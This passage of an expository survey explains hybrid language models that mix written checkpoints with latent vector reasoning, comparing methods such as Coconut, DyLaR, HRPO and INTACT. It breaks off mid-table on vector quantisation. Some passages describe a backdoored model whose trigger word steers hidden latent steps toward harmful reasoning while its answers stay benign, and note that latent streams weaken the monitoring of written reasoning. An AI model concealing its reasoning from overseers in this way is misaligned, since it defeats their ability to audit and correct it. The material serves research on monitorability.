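# Alternating written checkpoints with latent reasoning in language models

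## Latent steps, written steps and what a checkpoint is

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It usually does better on a hard question if it writes out some working before the answer, called a chain of thought (CoT). In latent reasoning, the model leaves some or all of the working unwritten and passes the result of one step to the next as a vector, a long list of numbers that nobody can read directly. A hybrid model runs a few latent steps, writes down a discrete intermediate state, usually words or numbers, and continues from there. This written state is called a checkpoint, a word engineers also use for a saved stage of training.

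A short arithmetic problem shows the three possibilities. Someone has 12 boxes of 7 pens, sells 19 pens and shares the rest equally among 5 people. How many pens does each person get?

| Form | What follows the question | Values a reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| All written | "12 × 7 = 84", "84 − 19 = 65", "65 ÷ 5 = 13" | 84, 65, 13 |
| All latent | vectors, then "13" | 13 |
| Alternating | vectors, "84", vectors, "65", vectors, "13" | 84, 65, 13 |

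The alternating form shows a reader the same three values as the written form, but not the operations that produced them. Hybrid models are built in the hope that such values keep the reasoning checkable while the vectors between them save time or add power. Whether they do depends on when a written checkpoint constrains or reveals what the model computes, and when it only appears alongside the computation.

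### From hidden state to token and back

Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. The model first looks up a learned vector, the embedding, for each input token. Each layer then transforms these vectors, partly by mixing in information from earlier positions through a mechanism called attention. The vector at a given position and layer is a hidden state, and one run of the input through all the layers is a forward pass.

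At the end of a forward pass, the model multiplies the top hidden state h by a matrix W with one row per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, softmax(Wh), and the decoding procedure picks one token. The model looks up that token's embedding, appends it to the input, and starts again at the bottom layer. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe this in their survey *The Latent Space* as a round trip between an explicit space of symbols and a latent space of continuous vectors. Written CoT makes this trip at every token. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of latent reasoning in chess, likens each trip to a collapse because one token stands in for the whole state that produced it.

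When a hidden state is collapsed into one token, the choice among V tokens carries at most log₂ V bits, so a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 16.6 bits a token. A hidden state of 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers takes up 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) makes the same comparison, with about 15 bits for a token and 40,960 for a vector of 2,560 numbers.

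This comparison overstates the vector's capacity, because raw storage is not the same as usable information. Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026) make a more careful comparison in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*. A written rationale of N tokens carries at most N log₂ V bits, and in practice far fewer, because grammar and sense rule out most sequences. For a latent chain, they multiply the number of steps, the vectors per step, the dimensions of each vector and the reliable bits per dimension. The last factor is uncertain because small differences between vectors may be noise that later layers ignore. Chen and colleagues warn that the vectors may also carry spurious correlations. Some problems don't need the extra capacity. The pens problem needs little more than the number 84, which a single token can hold without loss if the vocabulary has one for it. The limited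 capacity of written tokens matters more when one value summarises the model's state badly, for instance when several candidate routes are still open.

Besides the token, the model keeps data from each layer at each earlier position in the KV cache, and later positions attend to it. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes this cache as "depth-frozen" because only layers above a given layer can read what that layer produced. Suppose a model with 12 layers works out 84 at layer 10 and does not write it. At the next position, only layers 11 and 12 can use that result, which leaves little room to subtract 19 and divide by 5. If the model writes "84", the number becomes input to the first layer, and all 12 layers can use it. Writing the value also lets people see it.

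### Coconut

Latent reasoning is meant to give the model a fresh run without the writing. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, December 2024) introduced Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. On the pens problem, the model would receive the question, followed by a special marker that switches it to latent mode. It would run a forward pass and take the top hidden state at the last position. Instead of choosing a token, it would place that vector where the next token's embedding would have gone, then run another forward pass to get the next vector, and so on. After a set number of vectors, a closing marker would switch the model back to ordinary text, and it would write "13". Hao and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide when to stop, but it did about as well as a fixed number of steps, so they mostly kept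 the number fixed.

A model trained on text has never met its own hidden states as input, and it has to learn to use them. The training curriculum starts from written solutions and takes the text away step by step. With two vectors for each written step, which is the setting Hao and colleagues used for arithmetic, it would treat the pens problem as follows:

1. The model trains on the full written solution.
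2. Two vectors replace "12 × 7 = 84", and the model must still write the subtraction, the division and the answer.
3. Four vectors replace the first two lines, and the model writes the division and the answer.
4. Six vectors replace all three lines, and the model writes only the answer.

At each stage, the loss, which is the error that training reduces, counts only the remaining text after the vectors. Hao and colleagues stress that this pushes a vector to help predict later text, not to encode the deleted line. A vector that replaces "12 × 7 = 84" may well contain 84, but training does not require it to.

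The curriculum was essential. When Hao and colleagues trained a model directly on the all-latent form, it did no better than one with no intermediate reasoning. Chen and colleagues later looked at why, using the same small base model and similar arithmetic data. When the model had only the final answer to learn from, the training signal concentrated on the first latent step and little reached the later ones. The hidden states also drifted away from the region that the embeddings of written reasoning occupy. Written steps left in place right after the latent vectors supply a much closer signal, so even a Coconut model that ends up fully latent learns its latent steps with the help of text.

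The original experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Their absolute scores are now only of historical interest, but the comparisons between variants still matter. GSM8k is a set of grade-school math word problems. In ProsQA, which Hao and colleagues built, the model must find a valid path through linked statements about invented categories ("every yumpus is a rempus").

| GPT-2 variant | GSM8k accuracy | ProsQA accuracy |
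|---|---|---|
| Written CoT | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| No intermediate reasoning | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without the curriculum | 14.4% | 76.1% |
| Curriculum, with no vectors in place of the text | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Curriculum, with pause tokens in place of the text | 24.1% | 96.6% |

On arithmetic, Coconut achieved about two thirds of the gain from written CoT while generating roughly 8 tokens instead of 25. The fed-back vectors seem to have contributed to this gain, since pause tokens (learned filler that adds positions but carries no result forward) scored ten points lower. On ProsQA, most of the improvement over written CoT came from the way the model was trained, since a model that went through the curriculum and then used no vectors came within two points of Coconut. The ProsQA results therefore don't support the claim that vectors are better than words for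 planning. Hao and colleagues also note that computational capacity may not be what limits models on this task.

Hao and colleagues also made the model switch back to text after one or two latent steps and measured the probability it gave to each possible next category. In one example starting from "Alex", the leading candidate after one step was "lempus", at 0.33. After two steps it was "rorpus", at 0.87, which lies on a different branch. They interpreted this as a breadth-first search, in which the vector represents several routes at once and the model discards the bad ones as it goes, whereas written CoT would have to commit to one. This interpretation has been influential, but later work has undercut it. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a control model that had no fed-back vectors. They also found that Coconut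 kept its accuracy on ProsQA when they removed the latent steps.

### CODI and recurrent depth

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) keeps Coconut's feedback loop, applies a small learned transformation to each vector, and drops the staged curriculum. It trains one model on two tasks at once. As the teacher, the model learns to write the full CoT and the answer. As the student, it sees only the question, produces six latent vectors and then answers. A third loss term measures the average absolute difference between the student's and the teacher's hidden states, across all layers, at the colon in "The answer is:". This term adjusts only the student's side. The method is a form of self-distillation, in which the model learns to reach the state that its own written reasoning would have produced, without writing that reasoning.

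For the pens problem, the teacher's text would stop at 65. Shen and colleagues leave out the last written step because the teacher could otherwise copy "13" from it, and the state at the colon would contain little information about the reasoning. When they kept that step, accuracy on GSM8k fell from 43.7% to 31.7%. With GPT-2, the full method nearly matched written CoT, at 43.7% against 44.1%. With LLaMA-3.2-1b, a newer model of about a billion parameters, the gap was wider, at 55.6% against 61.6%. CODI's alignment term applies only to the end point, so the six vectors can divide the reasoning in any way that leads to it.

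Recurrent depth changes the forward pass so that the model, called a looped transformer, runs some of its layers several times before writing each token. The model in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish et al., 2025) has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers. Two layers take the input in, four form the loop, and two turn the result into a token. The loop starts from a random state and receives the embedded input again at every turn. With 32 turns, the effective depth is 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers. The number of turns varies at random during training so that users can choose it later. The training text doesn't need to include worked solutions.

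*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) builds on this idea with Ouro, a family of models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters that loop four times and were trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. Its developers report results that match conventional models of up to 12 billion parameters. Comparing models by parameter count favors looped models, because running a layer four times takes four times the computation. *Closing the Loop* (2026) therefore compares a looped model of 1.4 billion parameters with two conventional models, one of the same size and one of 3.9 billion parameters that takes a similar amount of computation to run. It also describes how to convert an existing model into a looped one, so developers don't have to train one from scratch.

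The output of a looped model looks like any other text. The model could write all three lines of the pens problem, or do the whole sum inside the loop and write "13" as its first token. The loop changes how much computation the model can do between one token and the next. Researchers measure this as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation without an interpretable intermediate state.

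### Bottlenecks and running commentaries

Suppose the alternating model has just written "65". How useful this checkpoint is depends on what information the model can still access when it takes the last step.

In one design, the system discards the earlier vectors and keeps only the question and the written numbers. The later latent steps then receive nothing from the earlier ones except the written "65". If that number is changed to 70, a model that goes on to divide by 5 will answer 14. In another design, the earlier vectors remain available after the model writes "65", so a model that relies on them can still answer 13 whatever the text says.

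Even a bottleneck doesn't guarantee that the model uses the checkpoint, because the model can still see the question. A capable model could redo the arithmetic from 12, 7 and 19 without using the "65". To rule that out, the system would also have to hide the question and pass on only something like "65 pens, 5 people".

In a standard transformer, the KV cache depends only on the tokens so far. Deleting the cache and running the same text through the model again reproduces it, apart from rounding. Ordinary written CoT therefore determines the state from which the model continues, even though it does not show what the model computed at each position. With latent steps, the visible text no longer determines that state. In Coconut, the latent vectors remain in the input sequence after the model returns to text, so every later token can attend to them. Hao and colleagues' ProsQA tests include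 hybrids of this kind, with k latent steps followed by the rest of the path in words. In these hybrids, information from the latent steps does not have to pass through the words, and rerunning the model on the visible text alone would not reproduce its state.

The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues goes further by running the latent stream alongside every written token. At each step the model combines the chosen token's embedding with the previous top hidden state and feeds the result in at the bottom. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token acts as a gate that scales each component up or down. Models of one billion parameters built this way matched or approached standard ones trained on about 1.5 times as much text. They also tended to write shorter reasoning. Wang and colleagues had predicted this, since the model no longer has to write down a result to process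 it further, but they treat the evidence as preliminary. The finding is still a concern for anyone who relies on the written reasoning, because the transcript gets shorter as more of the work moves into the latent stream.

Written text can also look the same while the latent steps differ. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, trained a Coconut-style GPT-2 so that a trigger word in the prompt pushed its latent steps towards harmful reasoning while its answers stayed benign. The model gave acceptable answers 91.7% of the time with the trigger and 94.2% without it, but a simple classifier could often use the latent vectors to distinguish the two conditions. Ramjee trained the model to behave this way, so the experiment shows that such a split is possible in a small model, but not how often one arises by itself.

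### Readable, used, faithful

Much of the disagreement about latent reasoning comes from conflating three questions: whether anyone can read a state, whether the model uses it, and whether the reading matches the use. In the pens problem, suppose a researcher applies a decoder to one of the latent vectors and gets "84". The state is readable, or more broadly inspectable, meaning that a person or a tool can recover its content. The researcher then edits the vector so that it decodes as "89" and lets the model continue. If the answer stays at 13, the model was not relying on that vector or had another route to the answer. If the answer becomes 14, which is (89 − 19) ÷ 5, the model used the value as the decoder's reading implied, and the reading is faithful. If it becomes 21, the vector affects the answer, but not in the way the reading implied.

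*Lagged Coupling* (2026) gives working definitions for the first two questions. A quantity is readable if a linear decoder recovers it better than chance. It is causal if editing along the direction the decoder reads changes the answer's score more than matched control edits do. The paper's subtitle, "Internal Representations Become Readable Before They Become Causal", implies that a quantity can be readable in a model before it affects the model's answers.

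Showing that a model uses the reasoning decoded from its latent vectors takes a further test. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) first checks whether the decoded reasoning contains every intermediate result of a reference solution in the right order, which its own latent method achieves on about half of the questions. It then takes pairs of nearly identical problems that differ in one intermediate value and checks whether the answer follows the decoded reasoning when that value changes. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) instead requires that the model give the same probabilities to any following text when latent vectors replace the written reasoning they stand for. This test needs no decoder, so a vector could pass it even if nobody can read it.

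Aswal and colleagues found that the influence of latent steps on the answer varied between tasks and models, and often came from only a few directions of the vector. A decoder may therefore find a real pattern in a part of the vector that hardly affects the answer. They conclude that latent steps are better treated as hidden computation than as hidden explanation, and that claims about how a model reasons need interventions and matched controls as well as decoder readings.

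The same questions apply to written steps. A written "84" can be read without decoding, which is a great advantage over a vector. But the model may still reach 13 without using the written number, and the only way to find out is to change the "84" and see whether the answer changes.

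## How hybrid models alternate text and latent steps

A hybrid model needs a rule for when to write text. Coconut's ProsQA hybrids took a preset number of latent steps, k, and then wrote in words. More recent designs choose where to write based on the content of the reasoning, the model's uncertainty, or a learned switch. Others write at every step and pass a vector along with each word. The designs also differ in what they pass from one step to the next, which may be the model's top hidden state, an average of token embeddings, or vectors from a second network.

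A latent step takes one forward pass, just as a written token does, so replacing one token with one vector saves almost no computation. Latent reasoning saves computation when one vector replaces several tokens, when less text stays in the context, or when the model needs fewer steps to reach its answer.

### Writing the parts that need precision

Yu and colleagues argue that most tokens in a written chain keep the text grammatical and connected but carry little of the reasoning. A small error in a number or operation, however, ruins everything after it. This suggests dividing the chain by content, keeping the mathematics as text and moving the language around it into vectors.

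*HybridCoT* applies that rule. Suppose a block of reasoning on the pens problem reads "there are 7 pens in each of the 12 boxes, so the total is 12 × 7 = 84". *HybridCoT* keeps the equation in the context as text and replaces the rest of the sentence with latent tokens. During training, distillation from the text directly supervises the latent tokens.

In *Learning When to Think Aloud in Latent Reasoning*, Zhou, Su and colleagues (2026) report that HybridCoT writes each block in full, then compresses it and keeps only the spans that a language model has labelled as mathematical. This shortens the context but does not reduce the number of decoding steps. Anyone auditing the model can keep the whole text by logging the output as it appears, although the model continues from the equations and latent tokens alone.

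HybridCoT reached 94% of the performance of a model fine-tuned on text-only reasoning, with 1.97 times less computation at inference. For example, if the text-only model solved 50% of the problems, HybridCoT would solve 47%. The mathematical tests included MATH and AIME, a high-school competition, and are harder than the grade-school math problems common in this field.

In Zhou and colleagues' method, VITAL, a small network called the gate reads the current hidden state and outputs a probability. If the probability reaches a threshold, the model writes a token and takes that token's embedding as its next input. Otherwise, it writes nothing and uses the hidden state itself as its next input, as Coconut does.

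The gate is trained on written solutions converted into mixed ones. An existing scoring model, LLMLingua-2, rates the importance of each token, and the top 20% in each step stay as text. Each unbroken run of other tokens, whatever its length, becomes one latent position. If every number and sign is one token, "12 × 7 = 84" has five tokens and keeps one. If that token is "84", the training example becomes a vector followed by "84", the same alternating form as in the pens problem. But the scorer might rate the multiplication sign highest, and a reader would then see an operation without a result. LLMLingua-2 was trained on GPT-4's labels of which tokens in a text are important, so its ratings reflect a judgement about the text and need not match what the model's own computation depends on.

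Zhou and colleagues choose tokens within each step because choosing across the whole solution often left the written tokens bunched in one or a few steps, which lowered accuracy. They then train the model with a curriculum like Coconut's.

After this supervised phase they use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and training favours the ones that score well. Their algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same question and compares each score with the group's average. It makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and the choices in below-average ones less likely. For a correct answer the reward is

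R = 1 + β(1 − T / T_max),

where T is the length of the attempt, T_max is a fixed maximum and β sets how much brevity counts. A wrong answer earns 0. With β = 0.5 and T_max = 100, a correct attempt of 20 positions earns 1.4, and a correct one of 60 positions earns 1.2. At this setting any correct answer beats any wrong one. On a question where every attempt is correct, though, length is the only thing that separates them, so training on easy questions pushes only towards shorter reasoning.

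In Zhou and colleagues' notation, a trajectory's length includes both latent positions and written tokens. If the reward uses the same measure of length, a written token lowers the reward no more than a latent step does, so training favours shorter trajectories overall rather than latent steps over written tokens. The reward has no term for whether a written token is true or helps a reader. If the checkpoints are informative, that is because of the training examples or because informative checkpoints are useful to the model.

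VITAL raised average accuracy over earlier fully latent methods by 9.6% on GPT-2 and 5.1% on Llama-3.2-1B, with reasoning of comparable length. These gains are relative, so a 5.1% gain for a model at 50% accuracy would be about 2.5 points. On Qwen3-1.7B, VITAL was more accurate than two earlier hybrids, and its reasoning was much shorter. Training used grade-school problems, and the main tests used the same kind of arithmetic with different wording, larger numbers or more steps. An ablation supports the content rule more directly, since keeping high-importance tokens gave better accuracy than keeping random or low-importance ones. This suggests that what the model writes affects its accuracy, but it does not show how the model uses the written tokens.

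### Switching on uncertainty

Other designs ignore what a token means and look at how sure the model is of it. The usual measure is entropy. If the model gives probability p_j to the j-th token of its vocabulary, the entropy of its prediction is

H = −Σ p_j log p_j.

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. With natural logarithms, a 98-to-2 split between two tokens gives about 0.10, and an even split gives 0.69.

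*Learning to Reason over Continuous Tokens with Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces HyRea, a framework that trains a model to alternate between text and latent steps. A supervised first phase replaces the predictable, low-entropy steps in written solutions with embeddings, giving the model examples of switching in both directions. GRPO then tunes the model's strategy with task-dependent rewards, so the finished model need not follow the original entropy rule. Zhao and colleagues report significantly fewer tokens on mathematical benchmarks, with equal or better accuracy.

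*Beyond Tokens* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the opposite rule in DyLaR, a method built to work on existing models without any training. At each step, DyLaR computes the entropy of the next-token distribution. The model writes the token if the entropy is below 0.1 and takes a latent step otherwise. If there are only two candidate tokens, the model has to give one of them a probability of about 98% before it writes.

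Both rules have a sensible rationale. A predictable step is easy to compress, so HyRea can save tokens there with little risk. Lv and colleagues, by contrast, reason that when the model is nearly certain, a single token captures its state well and a vector would only add noise, but when several alternatives are open, committing to a word loses information. This is close to Hao and colleagues' argument for Coconut, that a vector can hold several routes at once.

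The two rules would produce different transcripts of the pens problem. After "84 − 19 =", a competent model puts nearly all its probability on 65. DyLaR would write that number, while HyRea's supervised phase would tend to hide the whole subtraction. If the model's probability is split between subtracting the 19 pens before multiplying and after, HyRea would tend to write out that step, and DyLaR would handle it in vectors. An auditor looking for the point where the reasoning went wrong would probably prefer HyRea's text, because it shows more of the choices that led to the settled results in DyLaR's.

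Entropy is a rough guide to either, because it measures uncertainty about wording as well as substance. A model split evenly between "so" and "therefore" has an entropy of 0.69, seven times DyLaR's threshold, even though the choice hardly affects the meaning. Entropy can also be low when the model is wrong.

DyLaR has to build its vectors carefully because it never trains the model to accept them. It works in three stages:

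1. It averages all the token embeddings in the vocabulary, weighted by their next-token probabilities. The result lies among the embeddings, in a region where the model is used to receiving input.
2. It subtracts this average from the hidden state. The remainder is what the average failed to capture. DyLaR passes it through the output layer to get a second weighted average, and repeats the procedure once.
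3. It adds the two corrections to the first average, with smaller weight limits for the later one, and feeds the sum back as the next input.

The results cover eight benchmarks. Four are knowledge tests, such as TriviaQA, and four are science and mathematics tests, such as GSM8k.

| Model and tests | Written CoT | DyLaR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, knowledge | 50.3%, 481 tokens | 54.1%, 397 tokens |
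| Llama3.1-8B, science and mathematics | 64.6%, 742 tokens | 66.7%, 660 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | 48.2%, 418 tokens | 53.2%, 381 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science and mathematics | 77.6%, 647 tokens | 79.3%, 552 tokens |

Accuracy rose and length fell in every row, but the token counts include only correct solutions. Some averages are exactly 512 or 1,024, which suggests that many answers hit a length limit. If so, a method that writes less would gain accuracy simply by finishing more often. Lv and colleagues also report that average inference time rose by about 5%, so the shorter answers were not necessarily faster to produce.

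The DyLaR ablations measure the effect of switching between text and latent steps separately from the effect of the latent vectors. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 68.0% with written CoT and 70.4% with DyLaR. With latent steps throughout and no switching, it scored 69.2% and used 1,003 tokens instead of 871. On TriviaQA, it scored 28.4% with written CoT, 36.1% with DyLaR and 32.1% without switching. Switching therefore accounts for about half of DyLaR's gain over written CoT on both tests. The whole gain on MATH500 is about 12 problems, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

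### Adding a vector to every written token

The methods so far alternate between text and vectors. In a third family, the model samples a token at every step, as usual, but its next input combines that token's embedding with information from the previous step. The transcript has no gaps, but the model passes forward more than the transcript.

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Latent Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, call their version hybrid reasoning policy optimization, or HRPO. It too starts from the hidden state and turns it into an average of token embeddings, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities. If ê is the embedding of the sampled token and m is this average, the next input during reasoning is

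e = a ⊙ ê + √(1 − a²) ⊙ (i ⊙ m).

Here ⊙ denotes component-by-component multiplication of two vectors. The gates a and i have values between 0 and 1, and both depend on the sampled token, so that token affects how much of the average enters the input. At the start of training, a is close to 1 and the input is almost an ordinary embedding. Some latent signal still enters, since a = 0.99 gives the second term a weight of 0.14 before i reduces it. Once the reasoning ends, the model writes its answer in the ordinary way.

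If the model samples "84" but also gave some probability to "74", the average passes some information about "74" to the next step that the text alone would lose.

Sampling makes reinforcement learning possible here. In a purely latent chain like Coconut's, the same question produces the same vectors every time, so there are no alternative attempts to compare, and the vectors have no probabilities for training to raise or lower. HRPO's model samples a token at each step, so several runs on one question diverge, and each token has a known probability. Yue and colleagues score a run 1 if its answer is correct and 0 if not, then compare that score with the group's average. If two of four runs succeed, the average is 0.5, and training raises the probability of the tokens in the two successful runs and lowers it in the other two. The vectors change when the model's parameters do, so each run can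 be used for only one update. The method needs no worked solutions, because only the final answer is scored.

VITAL's latent steps have no token to sample. The randomness comes instead from the gate, which assigns a probability to producing no text, and GRPO can adjust that probability.

Yue and colleagues tested HRPO on Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. On five science and mathematics benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 61.7% and the larger 70.0%, compared with 60.7% and 69.1% with ordinary GRPO. On five knowledge benchmarks, where the models also received retrieved documents, HRPO averaged 33.7% and 38.0%, compared with 30.7% and 36.7% for the best conventional method at each size. The average gains were about one to three points, and the larger model did slightly worse with HRPO than with GRPO on two of the ten benchmarks.

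HRPO's design does not itself save tokens, but its completions became shorter over training, sharply so with one gate setting. In the runs where Yue and colleagues tracked the gate, the share of the latent signal rose steadily, even though the reward depended only on the answer. If this trend held at larger scale, a model that starts out reasoning almost entirely through its text could come to rely on the text less as training goes on, while the transcript still looks complete. The transcripts in their examples were readable, though one switched from English into Chinese partway through.

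Both teams also tried feeding the raw hidden state back into a model not prepared for it. Yue and colleagues' model produced nonsense and got zero reward, and Lv and colleagues' model scored 0% on both MATH500 and TriviaQA. Hidden states don't match input embeddings, which is why HRPO and DyLaR feed back averages of embeddings instead.

The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues does feed back the raw top state, and it can do so because the model learns to use it during pretraining. With h for the previous top state and e for the sampled token's embedding, the next input is

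W_H h ⊙ σ(W_G e).

W_H and W_G are learned matrices, and σ squeezes each component of the token's side to between 0 and 1. HRPO instead adds the token's embedding as a separate term, which dominates at first. Wang and colleagues avoided a simple sum because they worried that the model could learn to ignore h, though a small test of such a sum showed no sign of this. They also doubt that HRPO's averages of embeddings serve the same purpose, because it is unclear whether these averages give the lower layers access to what the upper layers computed.

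An ordinary transformer trains on all positions of a text at once, because the correct tokens are known in advance. With this feedback, training would have to go through the text in order, because the input at each position depends on the finished state at the previous one. Wang and colleagues avoid this by repeating the whole pass. After an ordinary first pass, they shift every top state one place to the right, combine it with the token there, and run the model again over all positions at once. After k passes, information has travelled k − 1 positions through the feedback.

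In the longer runs, the first 75% of training used ordinary single passes. When the remaining 25% used only two passes, the feedback became unstable over longer stretches. Replacing a few of the two-pass batches with three-pass batches, which made up 3% of the total, kept the feedback stable over 30 steps.

The cleanest comparison uses one set of weights and turns the feedback on or off while the model writes. For a model trained on 400 billion tokens and then tuned to follow instructions, feedback raised the GSM8k score from 67.9% to 71.0% and lowered the MATH-500 score from 46.0% to 45.4%. A conventional model trained on the same number of tokens scored 68.4% and 46.4%. The feedback model used 28% more training computation. A run with 50% more computation did better on MATH-500, scoring 49.0% with feedback and 45.4% without. Wang and colleagues saw shorter reasoning in their base models,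 but the effect was weaker after instruction tuning or when the prompt contained worked examples. They suspect the examples, which used ordinary step-by-step reasoning, taught the model to write out every step again.

The persistence of the hidden stream matters more for checkpoints than these scores do. A full-bandwidth transformer keeps traces of every earlier state in its KV cache, where all later tokens can attend to them, whereas a classical recurrent network overwrites its state at each step. The chain of top states also runs unbroken through everything the model writes, so the model never restarts from the words alone.

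An auditor with access to the weights could still recover the stream of hidden states from a transcript. An ordinary pass over the saved text does not rebuild the cache, but replaying the text in order does, because each state follows from the tokens and states before it. Wang and colleagues also found a faster approximation. On four solutions averaging 420 tokens, three parallel passes rebuilt the cache with an error of about 1.2%, and the most likely next token agreed at 99.88% of positions. The auditor would still have to interpret the recovered states, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes the written reasoning harder to monitor.

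### Vectors first, text afterwards

The simplest pattern switches once, from latent steps to text. *INTACT* (Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model's parameters unchanged during training and adds an encoder of 107 million parameters, which supplies 16 vectors after the question. The language model then writes the rest of its reasoning and the answer as ordinary text.

The encoder produces the 16 vectors in blocks of four. It makes the first block from the model's hidden states over the question. The model then processes the question with this block attached, and the encoder uses the new hidden states to make the next block. This repeats until there are four blocks. A 60-token question therefore takes up 76 positions before the model writes its first word.

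Training teaches the encoder to produce blocks of vectors that can each replace a written step. On the pens problem, one copy of the model would receive the question and "12 × 7 = 84", while another would receive the question and the first block. Both would then receive the rest of the text, beginning with "84 − 19 = 65". The encoder is trained to make the second copy's predictions for that text match the first copy's. For the second copy to predict the opening "84", the vectors have to convey the product or help the model recompute it. In the next round, two blocks replace two lines.

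At inference, the encoder builds all 16 vectors from the question and the preceding blocks because there are no written steps to convert. The product 84 might therefore never appear in the text.

The first stage also has an objective that keeps the model's free writing close to what it would have written without the vectors. In a test on Qwen2.5-3B, removing this objective cut GSM8k accuracy from 78.8% to 42.9% and left answers only 80 tokens long. A later stage uses reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. The vectors are deterministic, so the variation between attempts comes from the text the model samples after them.

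| Frozen model | GSM8k accuracy, alone and with INTACT | Tokens written, alone and with INTACT |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.0%, 48.7% | 252, 215 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 75.8%, 79.3% | 261, 195 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.3%, 83.6% | 754, 182 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.6%, 79.7% | 273, 145 |

INTACT's benefit is much smaller than the third row suggests. The 8B model often kept writing after it had answered, because the prompt lacked the chat format it was trained with. With that format, the frozen model scored 78.4%, which reduces the gain from 11 points to about 5. The Llama-3.2-3B row is more reliable. That model used 211 positions instead of 261, counting the 16 latent positions, and the average time per problem fell by 19%.

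At 1 billion parameters, INTACT did worse than methods that reason almost entirely in vectors, but at 3 and 8 billion it did better. The best of those methods reached 57.3% on the 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 70.0% on the 3-billion-parameter one. Ordinary fine-tuning on full worked solutions from a different data set did better than INTACT at every size, reaching 82.9% on Llama-3.2-3B, though it changes the model's parameters.

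Tire and colleagues tested whether the vectors depend on the question, since a fixed set can act as a learned prompt that makes any model answer more neatly. Before the reinforcement learning stage, the 8B model's accuracy was 84.4%. It fell to 70.9% with vectors made for a different question and to 77.0% when the four blocks were shuffled. The model therefore used both question-specific information and the order of the blocks.

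As a second control, Tire and colleagues trained 16 constant vectors, the same for every question, on a broad mixture of subjects. In mathematics, these did almost as well as the encoder's vectors, scoring 70.9% against 71.1%, so much of the benefit there may come from a generic effect on how the model writes. The encoder's vectors did better in science, at 73.6% against 64.6%, and on common-sense questions, at 61.6% against 48.5%. Tire and colleagues accept that nobody can directly interpret the blocks as the steps they replace.

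### What remains after a checkpoint

Latent thoughts can also persist when a model works over several turns. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) presents HybridAgent, a system that moves between text and latent thoughts and can call external tools. Its KV cache keeps entries from the text, the latent thoughts and the tools' outputs, and the system reuses them in later turns. A latent thought from the first turn can therefore influence a tool call several turns later, even if no message in between mentions it.

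In all of these designs, the model can still use earlier latent information after it writes a checkpoint, either because the latent positions remain in the context or because the hidden stream continues alongside the text. The checkpoints are therefore not a bottleneck. Keeping the text and discarding the latent vectors would constrain the model most, but HybridCoT does the reverse, dropping much of the readable text and keeping the vectors.

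The experiments are also small. The largest models with published sizes, used to test DyLaR and INTACT, have 8 billion parameters. HRPO's have at most 3 billion, VITAL's 1.7 billion and the full-bandwidth transformer's 1 billion. Apart from HybridCoT's competition problems and HybridAgent's use of tools, most of the tasks are school arithmetic, multiple-choice science or short factual questions, which a model can answer in a few hundred tokens. In such short answers a model has little need to refer back to what it wrote earlier, so these results provide little evidence about how checkpoints would work in reasoning that runs for many thousands of tokens.

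| Design | What triggers a checkpoint | What the checkpoint contains | Are earlier latent states available after it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HybridCoT | Mathematical content, labelled by a language model | Operations and results, kept when the rest of a block is compressed | Yes, as latent tokens in the context |
| VITAL | A learned gate on the hidden state | Single tokens similar to those rated important in training | Yes, as positions in the context |
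| HyRea | A learned choice, starting from examples that hide low-entropy steps | Mainly less predictable steps, at least at the start of training | Presumably, as embeddings in the context |
| DyLaR | Next-token entropy below 0.1 | Tokens of which the model is nearly certain | Yes, as positions in the context |
| HRPO | None needed, since the model writes at every step | Complete text | Yes, blended into the input at each reasoning step |
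| Full-bandwidth transformer | None needed, since the model writes at every step | Complete text | Yes, through the cache and the continuing feedback |
| INTACT | The end of a fixed block of 16 vectors | The remaining reasoning and the answer | Yes, as a prefix that stays in the context |
| HybridAgent | A switch back to text during generation | Text and tool calls | Yes, across turns |

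## Discrete codes that are not words

A checkpoint doesn't have to consist of words. On the pens problem, a model could write "#417" instead of "12 × 7 = 84" and then go on to the subtraction. The symbol is discrete because it is one entry in a fixed list, so anyone can copy it, store it and check whether it appears again. But it is not readable, because a person can't tell from "#417" that the product is 84, or even that the model multiplied. Several recent systems reason in symbols of this kind, including one whose developers claim that its symbols make latent reasoning interpretable.

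### Vector quantisation

The standard way to turn vectors into discrete codes is vector quantisation. A neural network called an encoder converts a piece of text into a vector. The system then finds the nearest vector in a codebook, which is a learned list of vectors, and passes on only that vector's index, meaning its position in the list.

Suppose the codebook has four two-dimensional entries and the encoder produces (3.1, 2.2).

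| Index | Codebook entry | Squared distance from (3.1, 2.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 14.45 |
| 1 | (4, 0) | 5.65 |
| 2 | (0, 3) | 10.25 |
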